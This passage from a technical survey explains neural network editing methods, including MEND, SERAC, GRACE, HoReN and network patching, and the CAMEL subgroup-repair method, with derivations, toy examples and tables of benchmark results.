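$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, u_j$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\, u^{\top}$$

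where $\delta$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The whole gradient is the outer product of $\delta$ and $u$. If $u$ = (2, 1, 0) and $\delta$ = (3, −1, 1), for example, the rows of the gradient are (6, 3, 0), (−2, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), which are all multiples of $u$. At a width of 10,000, the editor can work with the 20,000 numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ instead of the 100 million in their product. Ordinary training software computes both vectors anyway.

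Each token in a text contributes its own pair of vectors. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the resulting outer products, so its total change to a matrix can combine ten or even a hundred different directions.

The editor itself is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes $u$ and $\delta$ as a single list of numbers and returns two new vectors of the same lengths, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

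$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^{\top}$$

with a step size $\alpha$ that MEND learns for each layer. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, apart from a few adjustments specific to each layer.

To correct the toy classifier's output for the input (2, 1), plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of (2, 1) from the weights. Suppose that in typical inputs the first component has a mean square of 4 and the second a mean square of 1, as in the ROME example. An editor trained to change the outputs for typical inputs as little as possible could learn to divide the first component of $u$ by four, giving (0.5, 1). With a step size of 0.625, the weights then change by (−0.3125, −0.625), the same change that ROME calculates from its stored statistics. MEND has to learn such adjustments from examples, but it isn't restricted to this formula.

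### One training step and one edit

Each training step uses a correction, an equivalent input such as a paraphrase, and a randomly chosen unrelated input. It has four stages:

1. The original model processes the input to be corrected, and a backward pass gives $u$ and $\delta$ for each layer that MEND may change.
2. The editor transforms these vectors and produces a temporary edited model.
3. The temporary model processes the equivalent input and the unrelated input, which gives the edit loss and the locality loss.
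4. A gradient step on the two losses changes the editor's weights. The procedure then discards the temporary model and leaves the original as it was.

A real edit uses only the first two stages, and the user then keeps the edited model. It takes one step and doesn't need paraphrases or unrelated inputs.

The two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{e}} = -\log p(y' \mid x', \tilde\theta), \qquad L_{\mathrm{loc}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}, \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}, \tilde\theta)\big)$$

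where $x'$ is the equivalent input, $y'$ its desired output and $\tilde\theta$ the edited weights. MEND minimises $0.1\,L_{\mathrm{e}} + L_{\mathrm{loc}}$.

| | Editable Training | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | Base loss | No term, since the model does not change |
| Success of the edit | Remaining gap between the leading class and the wanted class | Negative log-probability of the wanted output |
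| Input for the edit loss | The corrected input itself | An equivalent input |
| Locality | KL divergence between predictions before and after the edit | The same |
| What training changes | The model's weights | The editor's weights and step sizes |

MEND kept the central idea of the 2020 work, simulating an edit and then penalizing its side effects with a KL term. Its edit loss also favors edits that generalize. Training takes less computation too, because the original weights stay fixed. This makes $u$ and $\delta$ constants with respect to the editor's weights, so there are no second-order gradients to compute.

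Mitchell and colleagues set the editor's initial weights so that it returns its inputs unchanged and learning starts from the ordinary gradient. They also rescale $u$ and $\delta$, whose sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude. On a text-generation task, edit success was 0.86 with both steps, 0.27 without these initial weights and 0.02 without the rescaling.

### Small models: a close contest with Editable Training

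Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with other editors on the three small language models for which they had re-implemented Editable Training. Edit success is the average accuracy on the corrected input and its equivalents. In the text-generation task, the model had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten prescribed tokens, and they measured drawdown as the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

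| Editor | Fact-checking: edit success | Question answering: edit success | Text generation: edit success | Text generation: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.938 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.595 |
| Editable Training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.094 |
| MEND | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.225 |

On fact-checking and question answering, the three learned methods (Editable Training, KnowledgeEditor and MEND) performed almost equally well, and none lowered accuracy on other inputs by more than 0.4 percentage points. On text generation, Editable Training succeeded more often than MEND and raised perplexity less than half as much. KnowledgeEditor succeeded less often than even plain fine-tuning, but raised perplexity less. Editable Training, which prepares the model itself for editing, therefore gave the best edits when there was enough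 memory to use it.

The result may even understate how well Editable Training works. To save computation, Mitchell and colleagues took a single gradient step per edit in their re-implementation, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues had allowed up to ten on CIFAR-10. But Mitchell and colleagues also let the method learn its step size, which they found worked better than a fixed one.

### Large models: MEND at 11 billion weights

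Editable Training needed too much memory to be used on the larger models, whereas MEND trained on a single graphics processor in less than a day, even for a model with 11 billion weights. This was partly because Mitchell and colleagues worked with one processor and did not use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. They note that checkpointing could have reduced Editable Training's memory use, but training would still have required a copy of the original model.

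The four large models left for the other editors were GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which continued text, and two versions of Google's T5, which answered questions.

| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7B): success | GPT-Neo: rise in perplexity | GPT-J (6B): success | GPT-J: rise in perplexity | T5-XL (2.8B): success | T5-XXL (11B): success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.195 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
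| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.137 | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that it is hard to translate a request's text into changes to individual weights, and that KnowledgeEditor's simple rescaling and offset can't carry enough information for a long answer. The second explanation fits its weak result on text generation with a small model. It fits the question-answering results less well, because KnowledgeEditor's score fell from 0.98 on BART to 0.04 on T5-XXL although the task was similar.

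MEND beat plain fine-tuning by a wide margin on GPT-Neo and T5-XL, but only by 0.89 to 0.87 on T5-XXL. Its main benefit on T5-XXL was speed, since MEND makes one weight change and fine-tuning took up to 100 steps.

On both T5 models, accuracy on other questions fell by no more than about 0.1 percentage points with any editor. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the T5 models may not have finished learning to answer questions, so an edit could also give them a little extra training on the task. Any general improvement would then hide damage to particular answers. The near-zero drop for plain fine-tuning supports this explanation, because the same method clearly harmed the GPT models. Accuracy also doesn't register a change from one wrong answer to another. The T5 results are therefore good evidence that MEND's edits succeed, but weak evidence that they are local. The GPT results are more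 informative about locality, because perplexity responds to changes in the model's probabilities on ordinary text.

The two editors also differ in where they change a model. MEND's designers chose to have it change the feed-forward matrices of the last few blocks. Editing the attention matrices instead, which control how tokens exchange information, lowered its success on GPT-J from 0.88 to 0.54. KnowledgeEditor, which learned where to edit, had changed mainly attention matrices near the bottom of the model. Which matrices are good to edit evidently depends on the editor, so neither result is much evidence of where a model stores its facts.

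### Learned editors for text since 2021

During training, MEND applies each edit to the original model, and it performs badly when edits accumulate. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied MEND to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, where its success on the corrected questions fell from 97.4 percent after one edit to zero after 100. Much of the later work on learned editors addresses this weakness.

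RLEdit, from 2025, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits, so it learns to make changes that still work after further edits. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the action is a weight change and the reward is the negative of the editing loss. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds to this a second network that selects which layers to change. The network takes $u$ and $\delta$ from all candidate layers as input, scores each layer and passes only the highest-scoring ones to a MEND-style editor. Its reward is the improvement over changing all the layers. HiEdit changed half as many layers per edit as RLEdit and performed 8.48 percent better on average.

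Like MEND's, HiEdit's loss includes the log-probability of the new answer and a KL divergence on unrelated inputs. It adds a penalty on the size of the weight change and terms that discourage undoing recent edits. But the KL divergence compares the model with its state just before the current edit, so thousands of small permitted changes could still add up to a large departure from the original model.

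*EMSEdit* (2025) drops the KL term because it slows training. It penalises the squared size of the weight changes instead, and lets the editor take several steps per correction. This returns to the weight-distance idea, which had worked badly in KnowledgeEditor, though it may work better with several small steps than with a single large change.

MEND's edit loss uses paraphrases, so it does not train the editor to make the model draw conclusions from a new fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) computes the loss on questions that require such conclusions. For example, a model edited to learn that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister should also be able to answer what year the prime minister was born. PropMEND also takes the new fact as plain text rather than as a question and answer, and edits lower layers than MEND does.

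They tested the editors on Llama 3.2 1B with RippleEdit, a collection of new facts with follow-up questions. A language model judged the answers.

| Editor | Answer appears in the new fact | Answer must be inferred | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
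| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

(The last column covers questions whose answers do not appear in the new fact.)

After a MEND edit, the model could repeat the new fact but was no better at drawing inferences from it. PropMEND raised inference accuracy from 9.2 to 22.4 percent, as much as placing the fact in the prompt did. Accuracy on facts that the edit should not affect also rose, from 27.7 to 35.4 percent, which a purely local edit could not cause. The editor had trained on 3,686 examples from the same collection, so its weight changes probably also made the model better at this type of question, which may explain part of the gain in inference.

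A second test partly supports this reading. It used questions about invented people connected to real places, such as which currency people use in the country where a certain person was born. PropMEND answered 64.0 percent correctly when the places and types of question were familiar from its training, and 17.7 percent in the hardest setting, where both were new. It still beat the other editors there, but what it had learned about inference carried over only partly to new material.

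MEND's architecture is still used with few changes. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts it to Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, which take images as well as text. The editor still receives $u$ and $\delta$ side by side and applies almost the same formula, but now to one chosen layer at a time.

### Back to image classifiers

KnowledgeEditor and MEND were first used on language models, unlike Editable Training, which started with images. In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied KnowledgeEditor and MEND to vision Transformers. They trained the editors on ImageNet photographs to change each prediction to another class that the classifier had ranked highly. They then tested the editors on real errors, using 2,354 photographs grouped into 16 types of confusion and 1,952 computer-generated images of objects shown as oil paintings or under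 stage lighting.

On the photographs, both editors changed too many unrelated predictions, and on the generated images, their corrections seldom carried over to other images in the same group. Yang and colleagues argue that such editors learn how to change the weights but do too little to select which weights to change.

Their own editor learns only which weights to change. A small Transformer takes the classifier's features for the misclassified image and outputs a mask that marks the weights the edit may change. Ordinary gradient descent then updates those weights. To limit the number of choices, the mask covers only the feed-forward parts of blocks eight to ten of the classifier's twelve, and selects whole rows or columns of their matrices.

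Yang and colleagues train this editor on artificial mistakes instead of collecting real ones. They paste a patch from one photograph onto another, which disturbs the classifier's prediction. The editor learns to restore the original photograph's prediction by taking five gradient steps on the weights in the mask. The edit loss is the KL divergence between the prediction for the original photograph and the edited network's prediction for the patched one. Editable Training and MEND use KL divergence to protect unrelated inputs, but here it measures whether the correction worked. No loss term measures the effect on unrelated images, so locality depends on a penalty that keeps the mask small. Training took about nine hours on one GPU.

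Yang and colleagues report generality and locality as curves because a user can move along the curve by changing the size of the mask, with a smaller mask improving locality and reducing generality. Averaged over the groups, their editor had a better curve than all the other methods, including KnowledgeEditor, MEND, ROME and several kinds of fine-tuning.

Further tests suggest that the editor had learned something about individual errors. Its masks overlapped strongly for images with the same confusion and much less for images with different ones. Averaging the masks for two or three images of the same confusion improved the edits. However, random masks also worked surprisingly well, and fell clearly behind only when the edit could change less than 1.65 percent of the classifier's weights. This suggests that with larger masks, much of the benefit comes simply from changing fewer weights.

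Newer image editors tend to calculate the weight change directly. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correct medical image classifiers with a single formula that confines the change to a null space, much as AlphaEdit does for language models. They say this guarantees that established diagnoses stay the same, but the guarantee can cover only the images used to calculate the null space. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) criticises earlier image editors, including that of Yang and colleagues, for requiring heavy computation and correcting mistakes one image at a time. It represents what a classifier learned about a whole class as a vector, and edits the classifier by adding, reversing or redirecting these vectors.

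## Correcting outputs without changing the weights

KnowledgeEditor and MEND compute better weight changes than a plain gradient step does, but the model still uses the changed weights for every other input. Another family of methods leaves the trained weights unchanged and overrides the model's output on inputs close to known errors.

The simplest of these methods is the lookup table, one of the two workarounds in common use in 2019. Deleting an entry undoes the edit completely, but an entry applies only to inputs that match it exactly. In the toy classifier, an entry that puts (2, 1) in class B does not affect (2.01, 1), which stays in class A.

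An entry can instead cover a small region. If the entry for (2, 1) applies to every input within a distance of 0.4, it also corrects (2.01, 1) and leaves (1.5, 1) in class A. At a distance of 0.6, (1.5, 1) moves to class B as well. With the gradient editor, any step large enough to correct (2, 1) also moved (1.5, 1). Covering a region requires someone to choose the distance. Two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, so most methods measure distance between the activations inside a network rather than between pixels.

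### Relabelled neighbours and a condition vector

Sinitsin and colleagues included two methods of this general kind among their CIFAR-10 baselines. One was a deep nearest-neighbour classifier, which runs an image through a network, finds the $k$ training images with the most similar activations, and predicts a class from their labels. To correct a prediction, Sinitsin and colleagues flipped the labels of the nearest neighbours until the classifier gave the wanted class. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it may also change the predictions for other test images that have the relabelled images as neighbours.

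The other baseline adds a condition vector to the activations. A small extra network, the encoder, computes this vector from a hidden layer's activations for the image to be corrected and the desired class. The editor adds the vector to the same layer's activations for every later input. The model has to learn this in advance, by training on normal classification with the vector at zero and on the edit and locality losses of Editable Training with the vector applied.

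| Method | Test error before editing | Drawdown (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, $k$ = 10 | 6.36% | 1.76 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, $k$ = 100 | 7.04% | 1.05 | 100% |
| Condition vector | 6.33% | 1.06 | 98.9% |

With ten neighbours, an edit caused as many extra errors as the best gradient editor did on an ordinary network. With 100 neighbours, an average edit caused about 105 extra errors instead of 176, probably because a single flipped label has less influence on any other prediction. But the 100-neighbour classifier made 68 more errors before any edit, which nearly cancels the gain from the first correction.

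The condition vector had a similar drawdown without the higher starting error, and it needs no gradient steps at editing time. Sinitsin and colleagues consider it simpler to implement than gradient editing of a prepared network (which reached 0.86) and almost as effective. It is a borderline case of leaving the weights alone, because adding one fixed vector to the activations of every input has much the same effect as changing the constant terms of the next layer. The change is also not confined to inputs near the error.

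### Patches for a fixed classifier

In *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers*, Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2018) proposed a way to adapt a good classifier that cannot be changed to data that have drifted from what it learned. Their method learns where the classifier now fails and trains a separate model, called a patch, for those regions. It assumes that the true labels arrive in batches some time after the predictions, so patching suits many related errors and needs far more data than a single correction provides.

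Kauschke and Lehmann (2018), in *Towards Neural Network Patching*, adapted the idea to neural networks. An error estimator learns to predict which inputs the original network will get wrong. The patch is a small network that takes activations from one of the original network's inner layers, so it can reuse features the original network has learned. When the estimator predicts an error, the patch classifies the input. Otherwise, the original network does.

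They tested this on ten streams of handwritten digits and letters that change partway through, with three types of original network. In one stream, the digits are suddenly flipped vertically and horizontally. A fully connected network without a patch averaged 29.64 percent accuracy on this stream. A patch with an error estimator raised the average to 87.97 percent, but using the patch for every input raised it to 90.75 percent.

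Across the 30 combinations of stream and network, the patch without an estimator had the highest average accuracy in 15, and the six variants with an estimator together had the highest in 11. Kauschke and Lehmann name the estimator's weak performance as the main drawback of combining the two networks. Training the patch only on the original network's mistakes made this problem worse, because such a patch performs poorly on inputs that the estimator wrongly sends to it.

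The main advantage of a fixed network is that, in theory, it can't forget anything, so it should be ready if the old kind of data returns. The estimator also undermined this advantage, because it kept training on the new data and forgot which of the old inputs the original network could handle. When the digits were turned the right way up again, the patched system forgot as much as a fully retrained network did. Mixing stored old examples into the estimator's training solved this but slightly reduced accuracy on the flipped digits.

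### Facts in an external memory

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of changing facts through a memory outside the language model's ordinary weights. The first adapts kNN-LM, a 2020 technique that improves a language model's predictions by looking up similar contexts in a store of examples. For each training sentence about a changed fact, they stored BERT's activation vector at the blank and the new answer. At test time, the system finds the nearest stored vector. If it is within a distance $\epsilon$, the system returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns BERT's prediction.

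They changed 32 facts in the released BERT-Base:

| Distance $\epsilon$ | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 28.63% |
| 6.5 | 6.25% | 28.50% |
| 7 | 9.38% | 27.33% |
| 8 | 9.38% | 20.29% |
| 10 | 12.50% | 5.91% |
| 12 | 12.50% | 2.29% |

No distance gave an acceptable result. At a distance of 7, the system got three of the 32 changed facts right but lost the correct answers to about 440 others. At 10, it got four right and lost about 7,700. Constrained fine-tuning of the same model reached 58.13 percent accuracy on the changed facts while keeping 23.51 percent on the others.

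Part of the trouble is that the stored vectors come from Wikipedia sentences while the test questions are worded using plain templates, so the nearest stored vector usually belongs to a different fact. This explains why even a very large distance didn't help with the changed facts.

The damage to other facts has a different cause. BERT learns to fill a blank by moving its activation vector at the blank towards the vector of the right word, so all blanks with the same answer end up close together, whatever the sentence is about. As a result, the memory in effect sorts its entries by their old answers when it should sort them by their questions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of changing Charles Darwin's birthplace from the UK to France. The blank in a sentence about William Shakespeare's birthplace also has the answer "UK", so its vector lies near Darwin's, and the system tends to change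 Shakespeare's birthplace to France too.

Zhu and colleagues' second test used Facts as Experts, a 2020 model by Verga and colleagues that combines a BERT-style Transformer with an explicit memory of subject, relation and object, partly so that people could update a fact by rewriting its entry. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the entries for 32 facts, the model gave the new answer in 46.88 percent of cases, and its accuracy on other facts stayed at 60.38 percent. The Transformer's weights still contained the old facts, which often overrode the rewritten entries. Fine-tuning the weights that connect the memory to the predictions raised accuracy on the changed facts to 75.00 percent and lowered accuracy on the others by 3 points. With a looser bound on these weights, the figures were 85.00 percent and 6.5 points.

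Zhu and colleagues conclude that an explicit memory does not necessarily make facts easier to change. They note that BERT-Large, which has no such memory, reached 77.50 percent on the changed facts and lost less than 4 points on the others. But their summary of best results gives BERT-Large only 72.80 percent, with a loss of 6.69 points. By those figures the model with the memory did better on both measures, so the conclusion is shaky. The test does establish that rewriting a memory entry is not enough when the weights hold a contradictory fact.

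### Deciding which inputs an exception covers

With both Kauschke and Lehmann's patches and Zhu and colleagues' nearest-neighbour memory, storing a correction is easy, but determining which inputs it applies to is difficult. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls this set of inputs the scope of an edit.

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a question falls within an edit's scope. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is within its scope, although the answer is a country. "Who is the UK deputy PM?" is outside the scope, although it closely resembles the edited question. A question about where Johnson went to university is also outside it. Editing methods mostly fail on cases like these, near the boundary of the scope.

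The crudest way to draw the boundary is to use a fixed distance. In earlier work, Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with a cache that stores the average final-layer activation of the corrected input. If a new input's average activation is within a set distance of the stored one, the cache returns the stored answer. They chose the distance for each task so that the cache harmed performance on other inputs about as much as MEND did, then also tried half and double that distance.

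| Distance | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: accuracy lost elsewhere | Question answering: edit success | Question answering: accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.70 | under 0.1 points | 0.70 | under 0.1 points |
| Chosen | 0.96 | under 0.1 points | over 0.99 | 0.2 points |
| Double | over 0.99 | 25 points | 1.00 | 22 points |

At the chosen distances, 6.5 for fact-checking and 3 for question answering, the cache performed about as well as MEND, but users would have to tune the distance for each task. When the model had to continue Wikipedia passages, the cache's edit success was 0.001, compared with 0.86 for MEND. These passages are about ten times as long as the questions and contain a lot of distracting text, so their average activation is probably not distinctive enough to identify the edited passage.

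### SERAC: a trained scope classifier

The 2022 paper replaces the fixed distance with a network trained to recognise scope. Its editor, SERAC, stores corrections as text and uses two small models, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model, alongside the original one. The scope classifier estimates, for each stored correction, the probability that a new input falls within its scope. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise the counterfactual model generates the answer from the input and the best-matching correction. The answer can therefore differ from the stored one, such as "the UK" to the question about where Johnson is prime minister.

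Both small models learn from example corrections, each paired with inputs inside and outside its scope. Neither needs access to the original model's weights, so the same editor can correct several models. Mitchell and colleagues used a single editor on T5 models of different sizes, with almost identical results.

The SERAC paper's harder question-answering test includes questions whose answers follow from the correction, and unrelated questions that resemble it. With ten corrections in place, SERAC's edit success was 0.913, compared with 0.515 for a cache like the one in the MEND paper and 0.478 for MEND itself. SERAC changed 2.8 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same, and the cache changed 13.2 percent.

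SERAC decides whether an input falls within an edit's scope separately from answering it, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure each part. The counterfactual model correctly answered 98.7 percent of difficult questions within an edit's scope, but the scope classifier recognised only 85.5 percent of them as in scope. In fact-checking, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6 percent of difficult claims outside the scope. Wrongly accepting an input matters because the counterfactual model correctly answered only 4.2 percent of difficult questions outside the scope.

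SERAC's standard classifier encodes the correction and the input as separate vectors and compares them. These vectors may be nearly identical for claims of 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A slower version processes both texts together. With a small BERT model as the classifier, doing so cut the share of wrongly changed fact-checking answers from 24.7 to 7.4 percent.

The model must also use the right correction once it is found. When Mitchell and colleagues kept the scope classifier but put the retrieved correction in the original model's prompt, edit success on the harder questions was only 0.278. T5 often failed to use the correction, much as Facts as Experts had failed to use its rewritten entries.

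### GRACE: a radius for every entry

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which needs only the corrections themselves, not the large set of example edits that SERAC needs for training. GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer of the model, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that the corrected input produced just before the layer, and the value is a vector that leads the rest of the model to the desired output. GRACE finds the value by gradient descent with the model's weights fixed. When a new input's activation lies within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output.

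GRACE adjusts the radii as corrections arrive. A correction far from all existing keys gets a new entry with a standard radius. If a correction is near a key with the same label, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include it. If the labels differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

In the toy classifier, suppose an entry assigns every point within 0.6 of (2, 1) to class B, and a user then reports that (1.5, 1) belongs in class A. The two points are 0.5 apart, so GRACE adds an entry for (1.5, 1) and gives both entries a radius of 0.25. Later corrections thus shrink a radius that was too large, but only after somebody notices the error.

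Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections to a small T5 model that answers questions, storing them under 137 keys. The model's score for word overlap with the right answer was 0.96 on the corrected questions, and on its original test questions it fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on the same corrections gave 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original ones. With GRACE, the model took about 1.3 times as long to answer. Users can inspect the stored entries or delete them one by one.

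The standard radius remains a compromise, because a larger one covers more rewordings but also more unrelated inputs. Correcting one fact with GRACE also doesn't update other facts that depend on it. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that changing the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last one.

### Routing in the editors of 2025 and 2026

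Recent papers call the choice of a stored correction routing. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, describe the failure of earlier memories on paraphrases as "fundamentally a routing problem". Their editor keeps GRACE's list of entries but scales every key and every query to length 1, so that only the angle between them matters. An entry applies when the cosine of this angle exceeds a threshold. Before the comparison, HoReN moves the query $q$ some way towards the keys it already resembles:

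$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, q K^{\top}), \qquad q \leftarrow \mathrm{normalize}\big((1-\gamma)\, q + \gamma\, \mathrm{normalize}(pK)\big)$$

The rows of $K$ are the stored keys, $\beta$ controls how strongly the closest key dominates, and $\gamma$ sets how far the query moves.

Suppose there are two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $\beta$ = 10, $\gamma$ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9. A paraphrase at 30 degrees to the first key has a cosine of 0.87 with it, which is below the threshold. The first key gets 97 percent of the weight in $p$, so the step moves the query to about 16 degrees from that key, where the cosine is 0.96 and the entry applies. An unrelated query halfway between the keys gives both equal weight and doesn't move. HoReN takes only one step because repeated steps would eventually pull every query, even an unrelated one, towards the stored keys.

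The HoReN paper compares editors after 1,000 corrections to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, on questions from zsRE:

| Editor | Changes the original weights | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | No | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| HoReN | No | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

GRACE behaved almost like an exact lookup table here. A larger radius would probably have covered more paraphrases but reduced locality somewhat. HoReN's combined score stayed at 0.93 or above up to 50,000 corrections. However, the unrelated questions in zsRE clearly differ in meaning from the corrected ones, so a score of 0.99 is little evidence of performance on near misses, such as questions about the deputy prime minister.

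Other editors use a similar gate but store corrections differently. RILKE, from *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), trains a separate module for each fact and applies the closest one only if its similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. Most paraphrases still reached the right module after many edits. *REPAIR* (2025) keeps edits in extra weights beside the original ones. Its training pushes the activation scores of edited and unrelated inputs to opposite sides of a threshold, and it removes edits that later cause too many errors. LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), selects the facts relevant to a question and then lowers the probability of the old answer. This suppression addresses the kind of conflict that Zhu and colleagues found in Facts as Experts.

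No routing rule has proved best on every data set. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) presents an editor that retrieves either one stored record or none. The paper selects the routing rule for each data set by testing on validation examples, and uses nearest-neighbour routing on CounterFact and a general-purpose text-embedding model on zsRE and a collection of multi-step questions. According to *LadderEdit* (2026), such editors are still weak on queries that are close to a stored edit but don't match it exactly.

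Memory use is another drawback, because every correction adds an entry. SERAC needs only about 3 kilobytes per correction, but an editor that stores a separate set of weights for each one needs much more. LadderEdit therefore compresses each weight update and restores detail only where tests of the model's behaviour show it is needed. For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory, which would move the corrections into the weights.

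## Repairing a classifier that fails on a subgroup

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive combines photographs of skin lesions from many independent medical groups. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), one of these groups studied moles in children and placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions. Goel and colleagues call these patches bandages. In their training set, 7,420 of the 15,482 benign images show a bandage and none of the 1,843 malignant images does, so the rule that a bandage means a benign lesion has no exceptions there.

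### Slices and worst-group training

*Slice-based Learning* (2019) addresses a similar problem a year before model patching. Developers write functions that pick out critical slices of the data, and the model learns to do better on them without losing overall performance. The paper compares this with simpler remedies, such as training a separate model for each slice or multiplying the loss on weak slices by a factor between 2 and 100.

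Group-robust training changes the goal of training itself. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\, \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It then scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group, so groups with high losses have more influence on the network.

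To test this, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The new goal was not enough with standard settings. The network memorised the training images, including the 56 rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group and training had almost nothing left to improve. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 76.9 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for ordinary training. On a collection of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was only 41.1 percent with either method.

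Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong, so that the network could no longer memorise all the training examples. Ordinary training now had low accuracy on the rare groups, with 21.3 percent on the worst one, while group-robust training reached 84.6 percent. Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so they added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With this term and further tuning, group-robust training reached 91.4 percent on the worst group, compared with 63.7 percent for ordinary training and 88.0 percent for training that showed the network each group equally often.

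### Translating images between subgroups

Goel and colleagues object that a worst-group loss may not stop a model from using the background or the bandage, and that a subgroup with few examples remains hard to learn. Their method, CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), generates more examples.

A CycleGAN is a pair of image generators that translate between two collections of images. For the benign lesions, one generator adds bandages and the other removes them. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to make images that the discriminators mistake for real ones. With this training alone, a generator could replace the lesion with a different one, as long as the result looked real. A CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which penalizes differences between each image and the result of translating it to the other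 collection and back. Training does not require photographs of the same lesion with and without a bandage.

Goel and colleagues trained the ISIC generators on only 100 images from each of the two benign subgroups. For Waterbirds they trained one CycleGAN per class, one of them on just 56 images per subgroup. Training on the celebrity faces was unstable, so they picked the best generators by eye from samples at several stages.

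### Training on both versions

The second stage trains a classifier on the original images and their translated versions. Its classification loss is a variant of the worst-group loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SGDRO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\, \max_{z \in Z_y} \mathbb{E}_{P_z}\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $Z_y$ is the set of subgroups in class $y$. Suppose the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 0.4 for waterbirds on land, and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. Group-robust training would minimise only the largest loss, 0.5. CAMEL minimises the average of the largest loss in each class, 0.5 and 0.4, so it aims to lower the loss on the weaker subgroup of both classes.

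The consistency loss penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image. For an image $x$ with $k$ translated versions $\tilde x_z$, one per subgroup, and average prediction $\tilde m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_z f_\theta(\tilde x_z)$, it has two parts:

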